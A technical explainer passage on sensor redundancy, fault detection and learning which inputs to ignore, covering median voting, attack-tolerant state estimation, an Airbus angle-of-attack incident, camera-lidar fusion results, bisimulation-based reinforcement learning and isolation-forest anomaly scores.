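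If at least 2*f* + 1 sensors measure the same quantity, a majority can mask *f* faulty ones, meaning that the output stays correct without anyone knowing which sensors failed. Three sensors tolerate one fault and five tolerate two. The median of 2*f* + 1 readings always lies within the range of the correct readings if at most *f* are faulty. The median has *f* readings on either side, so if it lay below every correct reading, it and the *f* readings beneath it would all be faulty, which is one fault too many. The same argument shows that it can't lie above every correct reading.

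With only 2*f* sensors, the *f* faulty ones might all report the same false value, and the readings wouldn't show which half was right. A single cause can push several sensors to the same wrong value, so designers can't assume that faulty sensors will disagree with one another. If they always did, *f* + 2 sensors would be enough, because the two good ones would form the only matching pair.

Detecting a fault takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If at most *f* sensors are faulty, any group of *f* + 1 includes at least one that works, and a seriously wrong reading will disagree with that sensor's reading. A vehicle whose two range-finders read 20 m and 27 m can therefore raise an alarm, even though it cannot tell which one to trust.

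### The limit for corrupted sensors

Few machines carry several copies of every sensor. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors a machine can tolerate when its sensors measure different things. Their model describes the machine by a state *x*, a list of *n* numbers such as distance and speed, which *p* sensors observe:

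*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C* gives the readings *y* that the state should produce. The error *e* is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one, because the model allows for deliberate attackers. The set of corrupted sensors is unknown but stays the same over time.

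Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can recover the state despite any *f* corrupted sensors if and only if every pair of starting states would produce different readings on more than 2*f* sensors. Suppose states *a* and *b* produce different readings on only 2*f* sensors. If the true state is *a*, an attacker can make half of those sensors show what they would show in *b*. If the true state is *b*, an attacker can make the other half show what they would show in *a*. The readings are identical in both cases, so no software can tell the states apart.

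The number of correctable faults is therefore always less than *p*/2. For almost all choices of *A* and *C*, it reaches the largest whole number below *p*/2 after *n* steps of readings. Three sensors then tolerate one fault and five tolerate two, as with simple voting, even though the sensors may measure different mixtures of the state.

"Almost all" is weaker than it sounds, because it excludes systems that engineers often build. Suppose the vehicle's state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and it has two range-finders and a wheel counter that measures speed. Two states with the same speed but different distances differ only on the two range-finders. The wheel counter can't help tell them apart, because a sensor helps with a fault only if it responds to the quantity in question. Correcting even one fault requires the states to differ on more than two sensors, so this vehicle can't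 do it. Replacing the wheel counter with a third range-finder would let it correct one fault, and the software could still work out the speed from successive distances.

The best possible procedure looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but this is computationally intractable in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose minimising a sum of error magnitudes instead, which is efficient to compute but may tolerate fewer faults. When several sensors each measure the same quantity once, this method gives the median of their readings. Their model leaves out ordinary measurement noise, so a working system also needs some tolerance for it.

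### A glass door

Suppose the vehicle now approaches a closed glass door. The door is 3 m away, and the wall behind it is 20 m away. The vehicle's lidar (a scanning laser range-finder) measures 20.1 m, its camera software estimates 19.9 m, and its ultrasonic sensor measures 3.0 m. The median is 19.9 m, so a vehicle that relied on it would drive into the door.

Lidar can miss a pane of glass and still return realistic readings. According to *GlassGuard* (2026), which describes a mapping system for robots, this can happen because laser light may pass through the glass, reflect off it at an angle or return only weakly. But sound bounces off glass. *Saranga* (2026) tested ultrasound on palm-sized drones, using walls of thin transparent plastic to show its advantage over optical sensors.

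None of the three sensors is faulty. The lidar and the camera measured the wall correctly, and the ultrasonic sensor measured the door. The vote fails because it requires sensors that measure the same quantity, and these sensors do not. The counting argument leads to the same conclusion, because scenes with and without the door differ on only one sensor. The readings are therefore the same whether the ultrasonic sensor is working and facing a door or broken and facing an open doorway. A procedure that looks for the fewest faults will conclude that the ultrasonic sensor is broken.

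A designer could take the nearest reading instead of the median, but this would cause more false alarms. If each sensor returns a false near echo once in 1,000 readings, independently of the others, the nearest reading is false about three times in 1,000. At ten readings per second, the vehicle would brake unnecessarily about every 33 seconds. The median is false only if two sensors return false echoes at the same time, which happens about three times in a million readings, or once every nine hours.

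Waiting for repeated readings is a better compromise here. If the vehicle brakes only after two consecutive near readings from the same sensor, isolated glitches again cause a false stop about once every nine hours, and the vehicle detects the door a tenth of a second late. Like the capped CUSUM test, this rule cannot distinguish an obstacle from a jammed sensor. But if the vehicle advances 0.1 m between readings, a real door should give 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 m, whereas a jammed sensor will repeat 3.0 m.

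The camera can also support the ultrasonic reading, even though its distance estimate missed the door. *GlassGuard* uses an image model to find glass, then uses the surrounding geometry to place the pane on the map. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes an earlier design that combines a depth camera with ultrasound. If the camera detects the solid parts of an object and the ultrasonic sensor gets an echo from the transparent part, the software fills in a flat surface at the distance of the echo. Both designs depend on their developers having anticipated glass. For an obstacle that nobody anticipated, the vehicle can at least store the disagreement alongside the median and slow down until later readings resolve it.

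### Predicting one sensor from the others

The test with the moving vehicle uses the wheel counter to predict the next ultrasonic reading. Engineers call this analytical redundancy, because a calculation takes the place of a duplicate sensor. The relation between the two sensors' readings may come from physics, as it does here, or from recorded data.

Engineers often standardise sensor readings before learning a relation from them, so that normal readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the standardised speeds of a vehicle's left and right wheels have a correlation of 0.9. If the left wheel reads 1.5, the best linear prediction for the right wheel is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. A right-wheel reading of 1.5 is within that error. A reading of −1.5 is about 6.5 times the typical error away from the prediction, although it would be ordinary on its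 own, since about 13 percent of Gaussian readings lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

The Mahalanobis distance tests all such relations at once. For a list of readings *x*,

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the list of normal averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair varies together. For two standardised sensors with correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

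*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²).

The readings (1.5, 1.5) give (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19 = 2.4. The readings (1.5, −1.5) give (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) ÷ 0.19 = 45. A Kalman filter's gate applies the same measure to the filter's residuals. Its 99 percent limit for two quantities is 9.21, so it would accept the first pair and reject the second. Some detectors for unfamiliar input apply the measure to a neural network's internal features.

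A large distance shows that a relation between sensors has broken, but not which sensor broke it. With three sensors, the software can leave out each in turn and recalculate the distance. Suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.9 and the readings are 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The squared distance is 2.4 without the third sensor and 45 without either of the others, so the third is the one that disagrees. This is another majority vote, but on relations. It cannot show whether a wheel counter has failed or a wheel really is spinning on oil.

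The measure also depends on clean training data. If the recordings include many slipping wheels and the estimated correlation falls to 0.5, the pair (1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of only 9.0 and no longer raises an alarm.

Faults that preserve the relation between sensors are a more serious problem, because the measure is least sensitive to faults that affect correlated sensors in the same way. If both wheel counters read 2.5 standard deviations too high, the squared distance is 6.6, which passes. Errors of the same size in opposite directions would give 125.

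### Shared causes

The usual case for redundancy depends on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three sensors is unusable for one hour in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors are unusable at the same time for about three hours in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's bad hours come from a cause that disables all three, the figure rises to about 100 hours in a million. Adding two more sensors of the same type would make the independent failures almost irrelevant but would not reduce those 100 hours.

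A flight from Bilbao to Munich in November 2014 shows how such a failure can make a vote fail. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes an Airbus A321 with three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Each sensor has a vane that turns with the airflow. During the climb, two of the vanes froze in place at an angle of about 4.5 degrees.

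The flight computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed by more than a set amount. When two sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the average as they are, so the computers always reject it first. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two. As the aircraft gained speed, the highest angle that the computers treated as safe fell below 4.5 degrees. After the crew switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not about to happen, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that had not frozen.

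The crew regained level flight about 4,000 feet lower, but had to keep pulling back on the stick. Switching off the third sensor's data unit made no difference. Technicians on the ground looked at the three values and suggested that the first two sensors might have frozen. The crew then switched off the second unit, which disabled the stall protection, and landed safely.

Software could have detected the fault by checking each sensor's readings for too little variation, a test that works even when most of the sensors are faulty. The frozen sensors reported a constant value for about an hour and a half, while a working vane would have moved as the aircraft climbed, turned and changed speed. Software could also have compared the readings with an angle of attack predicted from other instruments, since in steady flight without vertical wind that angle is roughly the aircraft's pitch minus its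 angle of climb.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit aviation safety organisation, describes an earlier case near Perpignan in 2008, in which two angle-of-attack vanes on an Airbus A320 also stopped moving. The sensors were separate and had separate wiring, but both failed because water had entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before, and it froze at altitude.

Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of error but not all. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, lidar and radar. Fog lowers the contrast of camera images and scatters laser light, which shortens lidar's range and reduces the number of returns. Radar largely resists fog, though water and dirt on its cover weaken its signal and reflective surroundings can produce ghost targets. In fog, a car's radar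 may therefore be the only sensor that detects the vehicle ahead, and a majority vote would discard its reading, as with the glass door.

Trusting radar by default is also unsafe. Possenti and colleagues mention a diagnostic method that treats radar as a fault-free reference for checking the other two sensors, which fails if the radar itself is faulty. Some test results may also make radar look better than it is. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) added simulated bad weather to camera and lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, because nobody had validated a model of how weather degrades radar. Its results can show what radar contributes when weather doesn't affect it, but not how much weather degrades it.

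### What adding a sensor achieved in tests

The table below helps show how independent real sensors are in practice. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera-only detector and one lidar-only detector on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last column multiplies the two miss rates to give the share of objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

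| Distance | Camera found | Lidar found | Neither found | Neither, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 81.3% | 84.4% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 57.5% | 69.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 37.9% | 57.1% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 22.9% | 37.9% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 46.4% | 60.2% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The camera found 8.6 percent of objects that the lidar detector had missed, but it would have found 18.5 percent if the two detectors' misses had been independent. Distance explains only part of the shortfall, because in every distance band the detectors missed more of the same objects than independence predicts. Some objects are presumably hard for both to detect because they are small or hidden behind something.

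A rule that required both detectors to agree would have dropped 31.0 percent of all objects, nearly half of those that either detector found. The loss would have varied by object type, since the camera alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks. However, Cao and colleagues counted missed objects but not false detections, so their figures do not measure how many false alarms a system would raise if it accepted every object that either detector reported. The exact percentages also depend on which two detectors are used.

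They used the pattern to weight each sensor by location instead of weighting all sensors equally. Their map estimates how reliable the camera and the lidar are at each distance, direction and density of laser returns. Such systems are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. The map raised the mAP of BEVFusion, a widely used network that combines camera and lidar data, from 68.5 to 69.6. Extra training without the map accounted for 0.3 points of that gain. For GAFusion, a newer network that already adapts its weights, the gain was 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

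In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) degraded one sensor at a time without retraining the network. They blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens, and deleted 90 percent of the lidar points to imitate severe weather. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on the nuScenes dataset.

| | No camera | Clean camera | Blurred camera |
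|---|---|---|---|
| No lidar | – | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Clean lidar | 64.7 | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Lidar with 90% of points deleted | 34.1 | 50.1 | Not reported |

Adding a sensor helped in every combination with a published result. Even a blurred camera raised the score by a point over clean lidar alone, and a clean camera recovered about half of the performance lost when the lidar was degraded. Fog degrades both sensors at once, so the combination that matters most for fog is the one with no published result. Deleting lidar points at random also imitates fog only crudely, because fog removes distant returns first and can add false ones.

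Losing a sensor completely does less harm if the network was trained with some sensor data missing. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a network trained this way, with data withheld at random. It kept 85.2 percent of its mAP without the camera and 67.3 percent without lidar.

This robustness has a drawback in a machine that should report faults. When Kumar and colleagues blurred the camera, the combined score fell by only 2.8 points, so the list of detected objects would give little sign that the camera needed cleaning. Possenti and colleagues likewise criticize sensor fusion in general for masking a degraded sensor without identifying it. They argue for separate fault diagnosis and have released software for testing it, with 94 routines that add labelled faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings.

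These tests all measure how well a system finds familiar kinds of object. There is less evidence on whether more sensors help with unfamiliar ones. In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods because they combine several inputs during training but then use a detector designed for a single input. Their detector compares the prediction from the combined inputs with the prediction from each input alone, which preserves disagreement that ordinary fusion would hide. It also adds a score for how far the combined features lie from normal ones.

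Suitable test data for lidar are scarce. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes how researchers created unfamiliar objects by inserting laser points from other datasets into driving recordings, or by resizing familiar objects. A detector that flags a stretched car might still miss an object whose shape appears in none of those datasets.

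## Learning which inputs to ignore

After a machine has removed noise and compared readings across its sensors, most of the remaining readings are accurate, but few matter for its next action. A car's cameras record clouds, shop fronts and the colour of every parked van. Processing all of this takes time and can lead a learned model to the wrong answer. In early systems, designers specified which readings mattered for each task. Later systems learn this from data, which saves designers work but creates another way to miss an unexpected event.

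### Choosing data by task

*An Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (Hayes-Roth, 1993) describes Guardian, an experimental program for monitoring intensive care patients. A hospital may measure 100 variables, such as pulse and blood pressure, several times a second. Guardian's reasoning software could not keep up with every value, so a separate perception component passed on only some of them.

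The reasoning software set a total data rate and gave each variable a relevance value based on its current plans. The perception component divided the total among the variables in proportion to their relevance. Suppose all 100 variables have relevance 3 and the total is 100 values a second. Each variable then gets one value a second. If Guardian detects that the patient's blood pressure is low, it keeps the relevance of blood pressure at 3, lowers that of the other 99 variables to 1, and cuts the total to 51 values a second to free computing time for diagnosis. Blood pressure now gets 51 × 3 ÷ 102 = 1.5 values a second, and every other variable gets 0.5.

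To catch urgent events, Guardian's designers gave each variable a range of critical values, and the perception component passed on any value in that range, however low the variable's current relevance. These values went into a queue that Guardian read in order of priority and then of recency. If the queue overflowed, it dropped the oldest of the least important items first. A critical value also triggered a new response plan, with a priority proportional to the danger.

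In an early experiment, this scheme cut the incoming data to less than 10 percent of the original rate without worsening Guardian's performance. But the designers fixed the critical ranges before Guardian started, so the rule protected only against dangers that they could express as a limit on a single variable, not against dangerous combinations of ordinary values. Hayes-Roth also points out that Guardian did not sense every variable continuously, so it could miss a critical value that occurred between two measurements.

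### Accurate input that misleads

Guardian's designers knew which measurements are relevant to low blood pressure. A model that learns from examples has to find such connections in the data, and several explanations may fit the data equally well.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes the standard example, a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so a rule based on snow fitted them as well as a rule based on the animal. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The cameras had recorded the snow correctly, but it harmed the classifier's decisions because its link with wolves existed only in the training set.

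Ribeiro and colleagues chose the photographs by hand and built the bad classifier on purpose, to test whether people would spot the flaw. Haug and colleagues incorrectly retell this as an accident that programmers discovered after the classifier mistook a dog for a wolf. Ribeiro's team showed ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each image had most affected the answer, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

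LIME, the method behind those explanations, covers parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) questions its result for the husky photograph because the outcome depends on the colour of the covering. If LIME covers snow with the snow's average colour, the image barely changes, so the test may underestimate how much the snow matters. *LIMEtree* reports different results with black coverings, which cast doubt on the snow explanation. However, it tested a general classifier that can also output "chihuahua", not the one trained on 20 photographs. The original classifier's pattern of predictions on the 60 further photographs is separate evidence that it relied on snow.

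A deliberately broken classifier cannot show how often such flaws arise by accident, but the same paper also describes an accidental flaw, in a text classifier. The classifier learned to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a public collection. It was right on 94.0 percent of test messages from that collection but only 57.3 percent of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would give about 50. It had relied on details such as message headers and authors' names. After people removed many of these features by hand, a second version scored 88.6 percent on the original collection and 69.0 percent on the web pages. A developer who looked only at test results from the original collection would have deployed the first version, which did worse on the web pages.

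### Using reward to measure relevance

People must recognise misleading features before they can remove them by hand. Reinforcement learning offers a way to measure relevance automatically. A program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose actions that raise its total reward. Any part of the input that affects neither current nor later rewards is irrelevant to the task.

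The bisimulation distance expresses this as a number. For two situations *s*₁ and *s*₂, it is

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = max over actions *a* of [(1 − *c*) × |*R*(*s*₁, *a*) − *R*(*s*₂, *a*)| + *c* × *W*].

*R* is the reward for taking action *a*, and *c* is a discount between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, pairs the possible next situations after *s*₁ with those after *s*₂, as closely as their probabilities allow, and takes the average distance *d* within the pairs. Because the formula defines *d* in terms of itself, a computer solves it by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances settle.

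Let *D* be the largest distance between any two road scenes that differ only in a billboard. The billboard doesn't change any reward, so the first term is zero. It doesn't change how the traffic moves either, so one can pair the scenes that follow so that each pair again differs only in a billboard, which makes *W* at most *D*. The distance between any two such scenes is therefore at most *c* × *D*. This includes the largest distance, so *D* is at most *c* × *D*. Since *c* is less than 1, *D* must be zero.

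A stopped car two steps ahead gives a different result. Suppose *c* is 0.9, driving one step earns 1, and hitting something earns −10. The first step earns 1 with or without the car. At the second step, driving on earns −10 instead of 1, so the distance from an empty road is at least 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. The distance at the first step is then at least 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. This comes from the future term, which makes an obstacle relevant before the vehicle reaches it.

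Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this distance into a training method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). They trained an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers *z*, to minimise

(‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖ − |*r*₁ − *r*₂| − *γW*)²

for pairs of recorded images, where *r* is the recorded reward and *γ* a discount. The difference between two lists then approximates the bisimulation distance between the images. Earlier encoders had to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the whole image, billboards included. DBC has no such requirement.

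The researchers tested DBC by placing moving circles or ordinary videos behind simulated figures that had to walk, run or spin an object. With plain backgrounds, a method based on reconstruction generally did best. With videos, DBC did substantially better than the other methods, and it still worked when it was trained with circles and tested with videos.

They also ran a motorway simulation with 20 other vehicles, clouds, shadows and changing light. DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for learning directly from the images and 107 metres for a related method called DeepMDP. But its average crash intensity was 2,673, compared with 1,958 for DeepMDP. The reward may partly explain this, because it added one point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.0001 points per newton-second of impact. An impact of 10,000 newton-seconds, enough to stop a 1,500-kilogram car travelling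 at 24 kilometres per hour, therefore cancelled the reward for one metre of progress, in addition to any progress the car lost afterwards. When an encoder learns from a reward which inputs are relevant, mistakes in the reward also affect what it learns to ignore.

Later researchers found problems with the method itself. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DBC's lists of numbers can grow without limit or collapse towards a single point. A collapse could happen if every recorded reward is zero, because the encoder can then reach a perfect training score by giving every image the same list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the usual distance cannot represent some distinct situations, because it defines the difference in reward imprecisely.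 This distance also fixes in advance how much weight to give current rewards and later situations, although the best balance changes during training. They propose a version that adjusts the balance as it learns.

### Separating what the agent can control

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether it is relevant to reward and whether the agent's actions affect it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task.) The paper's example is a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible.

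| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can control it | Curtain | Bird that the curtain scares away |
| The agent cannot control it | Weather | Distant plane |

Only the curtain matters when choosing an action. The weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather. Wang and colleagues call the other three kinds of information "noise", but "irrelevant input" describes them better because all three are accurate.

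Ignoring what the agent cannot control is not always safe. A driver cannot change a traffic light, but has to stop when it is red. Wang and colleagues therefore let the model discard an uncontrollable factor only if it develops on its own, has no influence on the things the agent controls, and affects the reward only by adding or subtracting a separate amount. The weather in the curtain example meets these conditions, but a traffic light does not, because the penalty for driving on depends on its colour. Wind would also fail to meet them if the agent were sailing a boat.

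*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) objects that the method tends to overlook uncontrollable factors even when they affect the reward. The objection is only partly fair, because the method's written definition counts such factors, a traffic light for example, as information to keep. But training also penalises the model for each piece of information it keeps. If red lights hardly ever changed the reward in the training data, dropping them might result in a lower training loss than keeping them.

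The table shows scores on simulated movement tasks, where the maximum is 1,000. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over three tasks and five training runs. Dreamer is a well-known method that reconstructs the whole image, and CURL learns by comparing altered copies of the same image. The last column is for an agent that received the true positions and speeds instead of images.

| Test | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | DBC | CURL | True state |
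|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 801 | 849 | 297 | 417 | 910 |
| Video background | 598 | 228 | 188 | 478 | 910 |
| Video and sensor noise | 563 | 212 | 80 | 354 | 920 |
| Video and shaky camera | 254 | 99 | 68 | 390 | 910 |

Dreamer was slightly better than Denoised MDP with a plain background and far worse with a video. DBC came last of these methods in every test, although it had won its own test with video backgrounds two years earlier. Denoised MDP's lead over CURL with a plain video was about as large as the spread between runs, so it is much less certain than its lead over Dreamer. CURL won with a shaky camera, perhaps because its designers happened to train it on randomly cropped images, which resemble images from a camera that shifts.

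### Newer tests with distractions

Many researchers now use the Distracting Control Suite, which adds videos behind a simulated figure, changes the figure's colour or moves the camera. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests agents on background videos that they did not see during training, so they cannot do well by memorising the backgrounds.

The order of the video frames matters too. *StarWM* (2026) uses one test with normally playing video and another with an unpredictable background. Normal video can be harder to ignore for methods that look for smooth changes, because the background also changes smoothly. An unpredictable background removes that cue, so the agent must use position in the image or the effects of its own actions to tell the figure from the background.

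*TaskSense* (2026) trains an agent to focus on the parts of the image that help identify which action it has just taken. With distracting backgrounds, its average score was 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. With plain backgrounds, it scored 708 and DreamerV3 scored 777. *TaskSense* describes the plain-background results as a match, although its score was 9 percent lower. As with Denoised MDPs, ignoring more of the image seems to lower performance when there are no distractions.

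In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) separated the four kinds of information in a 350-million-parameter model that could already predict video for many tasks. They left its image encoder unchanged and trained a new stage to divide the encoder's output into four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and only the two reward-relevant groups are used to predict the reward. They then retrained the part of the model that predicts what comes next and used it to plan actions. In the table, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

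| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Two with a new background | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| One with a new object to push | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| Three with a new maze layout | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| Four in new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

The biggest gains came when the background or the object changed. When the maze changed, which does matter for the task, CausalDreamer scored lower than the original model on all three tasks. Learning to ignore some changes may have made the model slower to adapt to others, but the evidence is weak. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task without significance tests, and the differences on two of the three mazes were under 0.03. All these scores are also far from an expert's.

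To see how a change of background affects the model, Jha and colleagues also rendered two tasks twice, with identical movements and rewards but different backgrounds, and measured where the model's internal values changed. In CausalDreamer, 79 percent of the change in one task and 74 percent in the other fell in the groups meant for irrelevant information, compared with 44 and 46 percent in the corresponding parts of the original encoder's output. The division is therefore useful, but more than a fifth of the change still reached the groups that predict reward, whereas under the bisimulation distance, none would. They did not test for the opposite error, in which relevant information ends up in the groups for irrelevant information.

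### The noisy television

One could try to keep an agent from learning to ignore unexpected events by rewarding it for surprise. Researchers already do this to make agents explore, adding a reward whenever the agent wrongly predicts its next input. The agent then seeks out situations it cannot yet predict.

This fails if something in the surroundings is random. An agent that finds a television showing random static can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps collecting the reward and stops exploring. The television may already be on, or the agent may press a button on the remote by accident and learn to press it again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits this example to Burda and colleagues (2018) and explains it using two kinds of uncertainty, either of which can cause a large prediction error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, while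 aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensor, which more data does not remove.

Suppose one screen shows 0 or 1 at random and another alternates between them. An untrained agent that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on both. The error on the alternating screen falls to zero once the agent learns the pattern, but on the random screen it stays at 0.25 because 0.5 is already the best prediction. Rewarding the agent for the error itself will therefore keep it at the random screen. If the reward is for a fall in the error, the agent gets none at the random screen but some at the alternating screen until it has learnt the pattern.

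Both *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reward this kind of progress. *Curiosity-Critic* also tested a simpler remedy, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar positions, whatever it sees there. The test world was half random, and late in training that agent spent only 52.8 percent of its time in the learnable half, hardly more than if it had wandered evenly. Another approach, which *CIG* (2026) attributes to an agent called Plan2Explore, rewards disagreement among several models. At the random screen, well-trained models should all predict 0.5 and therefore agree.

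These remedies work better for exploration than for raising alarms. Measuring learning progress requires repeated encounters, but a vehicle may meet a particular obstacle only once, so its prediction error has no time to fall. An alarm based on raw surprise would go off at the first encounter, but it would also go off at flickering advertisements.

### A mattress on the road

Suppose a car has learned which inputs matter from thousands of hours of recorded driving, none of which includes a mattress. One day a mattress lies in its lane. This scene is far from an empty road by the definition of the bisimulation distance, because driving on would lead to a collision and a lower reward. But the encoder learned its distances from recorded rewards, none of which depended on a mattress, so it may give both scenes the same list of numbers. In that case, any anomaly score that uses only that list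 will be the same for both, as with the lava and the rock, except that here the camera recorded the difference and the encoder discarded it.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. An encoder trained for walking should also work for running, because both depend on the same movements. It will not work for picking up objects, because objects had no effect on the reward for walking and the encoder will ignore them. *CF-JEPA* (2026), which keeps only the controllable part of a scene, reports a similar limit. The method handles background clutter well but cannot represent something uncontrollable that interferes with the task, such as a mattress on the road.

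The loss is possible but not certain. In the motorway simulation, the DBC encoder placed a dark wall, a bright car and a truck close together when each blocked the same side of the road. An encoder that has learned what a blocked lane looks like might put a mattress in the same group. A detector might also respond to the mattress because it hides some lane markings, since according to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors respond more to missing familiar features than to new ones. CausalDreamer's improvement with a new object is mildly encouraging, though its task already involved pushing an object. The distractor tests cannot settle the question because they reward an agent for ignoring new things in the background and rarely include a new thing it should report.

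One possible solution is to let the encoder discard data freely and have a separate detector check the unreduced data. Guardian did this in a simple form, checking every sensed value for critical readings regardless of its relevance. A range check works for blood pressure because doctors know which values are dangerous. No such range exists for camera images, so the detector would have to flag whatever looks unfamiliar, including many of the billboards, clouds and shop fronts that the encoder learned to ignore.

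Unfamiliar but irrelevant inputs could cause many false alarms. As an illustration, if the car passes one unfamiliar billboard a minute and meets one unfamiliar obstacle every 1,000 hours, a detector that catches both will flag 60,000 billboards for each obstacle. Waiting for a second alarm, which removed isolated glitches from the ultrasonic sensor, helps little here because a billboard stays in view for several seconds. There are no real false-alarm rates from the distractor tests because their scores measure reward.

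A designer could reduce the number of reports by having the system report only unfamiliar objects in or near the car's path. This also filters by relevance, but it uses an object's location rather than whether similar objects affected past rewards. The system would ignore most billboards and still report the mattress. However, it would also report harmless steam from a drain, and it would ignore a loose wheel rolling down a bank towards the road until the wheel came close. With a wider area around the path, the system would report the wheel sooner, but it would also report more billboards.

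## Learned scores for unfamiliar input

A detector that checks the car's unreduced camera images cannot rely on fixed limits, so designers train a model on recordings of normal operation and use it to give each new input an anomaly score. There are several kinds of score, and each misses different events. A score may measure how quickly random cuts separate the input from others, how badly a model reconstructs or predicts it, how far its features lie from normal ones, or how unsure a classifier is about it.

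Hodge and colleagues distinguish built-in detectors, which are part of the model that does the task, from separate detectors, which run alongside it. A built-in detector is efficient because the machine runs only one algorithm, but it relies on the model's own features, so it will miss the mattress if the car's encoder has discarded the information about it. Designers can tailor a separate detector to detection, and can even train it to catch familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. However, many separate detectors work with only one model, so engineers may have to rebuild the detector whenever they change the model.

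### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It needs no labels or neural network. To build each tree, the software draws a random sample of recorded readings, usually 256. It picks one sensor at random and splits the sample in two at a random value between that sensor's lowest and highest readings. It then splits each part the same way until every reading is alone. A typical forest has about 100 trees, each built from a different sample.

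Unusual readings tend to take few cuts to isolate. Suppose 255 range-finder readings lie between 19.7 and 20.3 m and one is 17.0 m. The first cut falls at random in the 3.3 m between the lowest and highest readings. Any cut in the 2.7 m gap below 19.7 m isolates the odd reading, so one cut is enough 82 percent of the time. A reading in the middle of the cluster takes many cuts to isolate.

To score a new input, the software follows it down every tree and averages the number of cuts, *h*. The score is

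2^(−*h*/*c*), with *c* = 2(ln(*n* − 1) + 0.577) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*,

where *c* is the average path length to expect in a tree built from *n* readings. For 256 readings, *c* is 10.24. An average path of 4 cuts gives 2^(−4/10.24) = 0.76, and a path of 12 gives 0.44. An input with an average path of exactly 10.24 scores 0.5, so designers look for scores well above that. (Most implementations stop each tree after eight levels of cuts and add an estimate of the rest, which is how a path can reach 12.)

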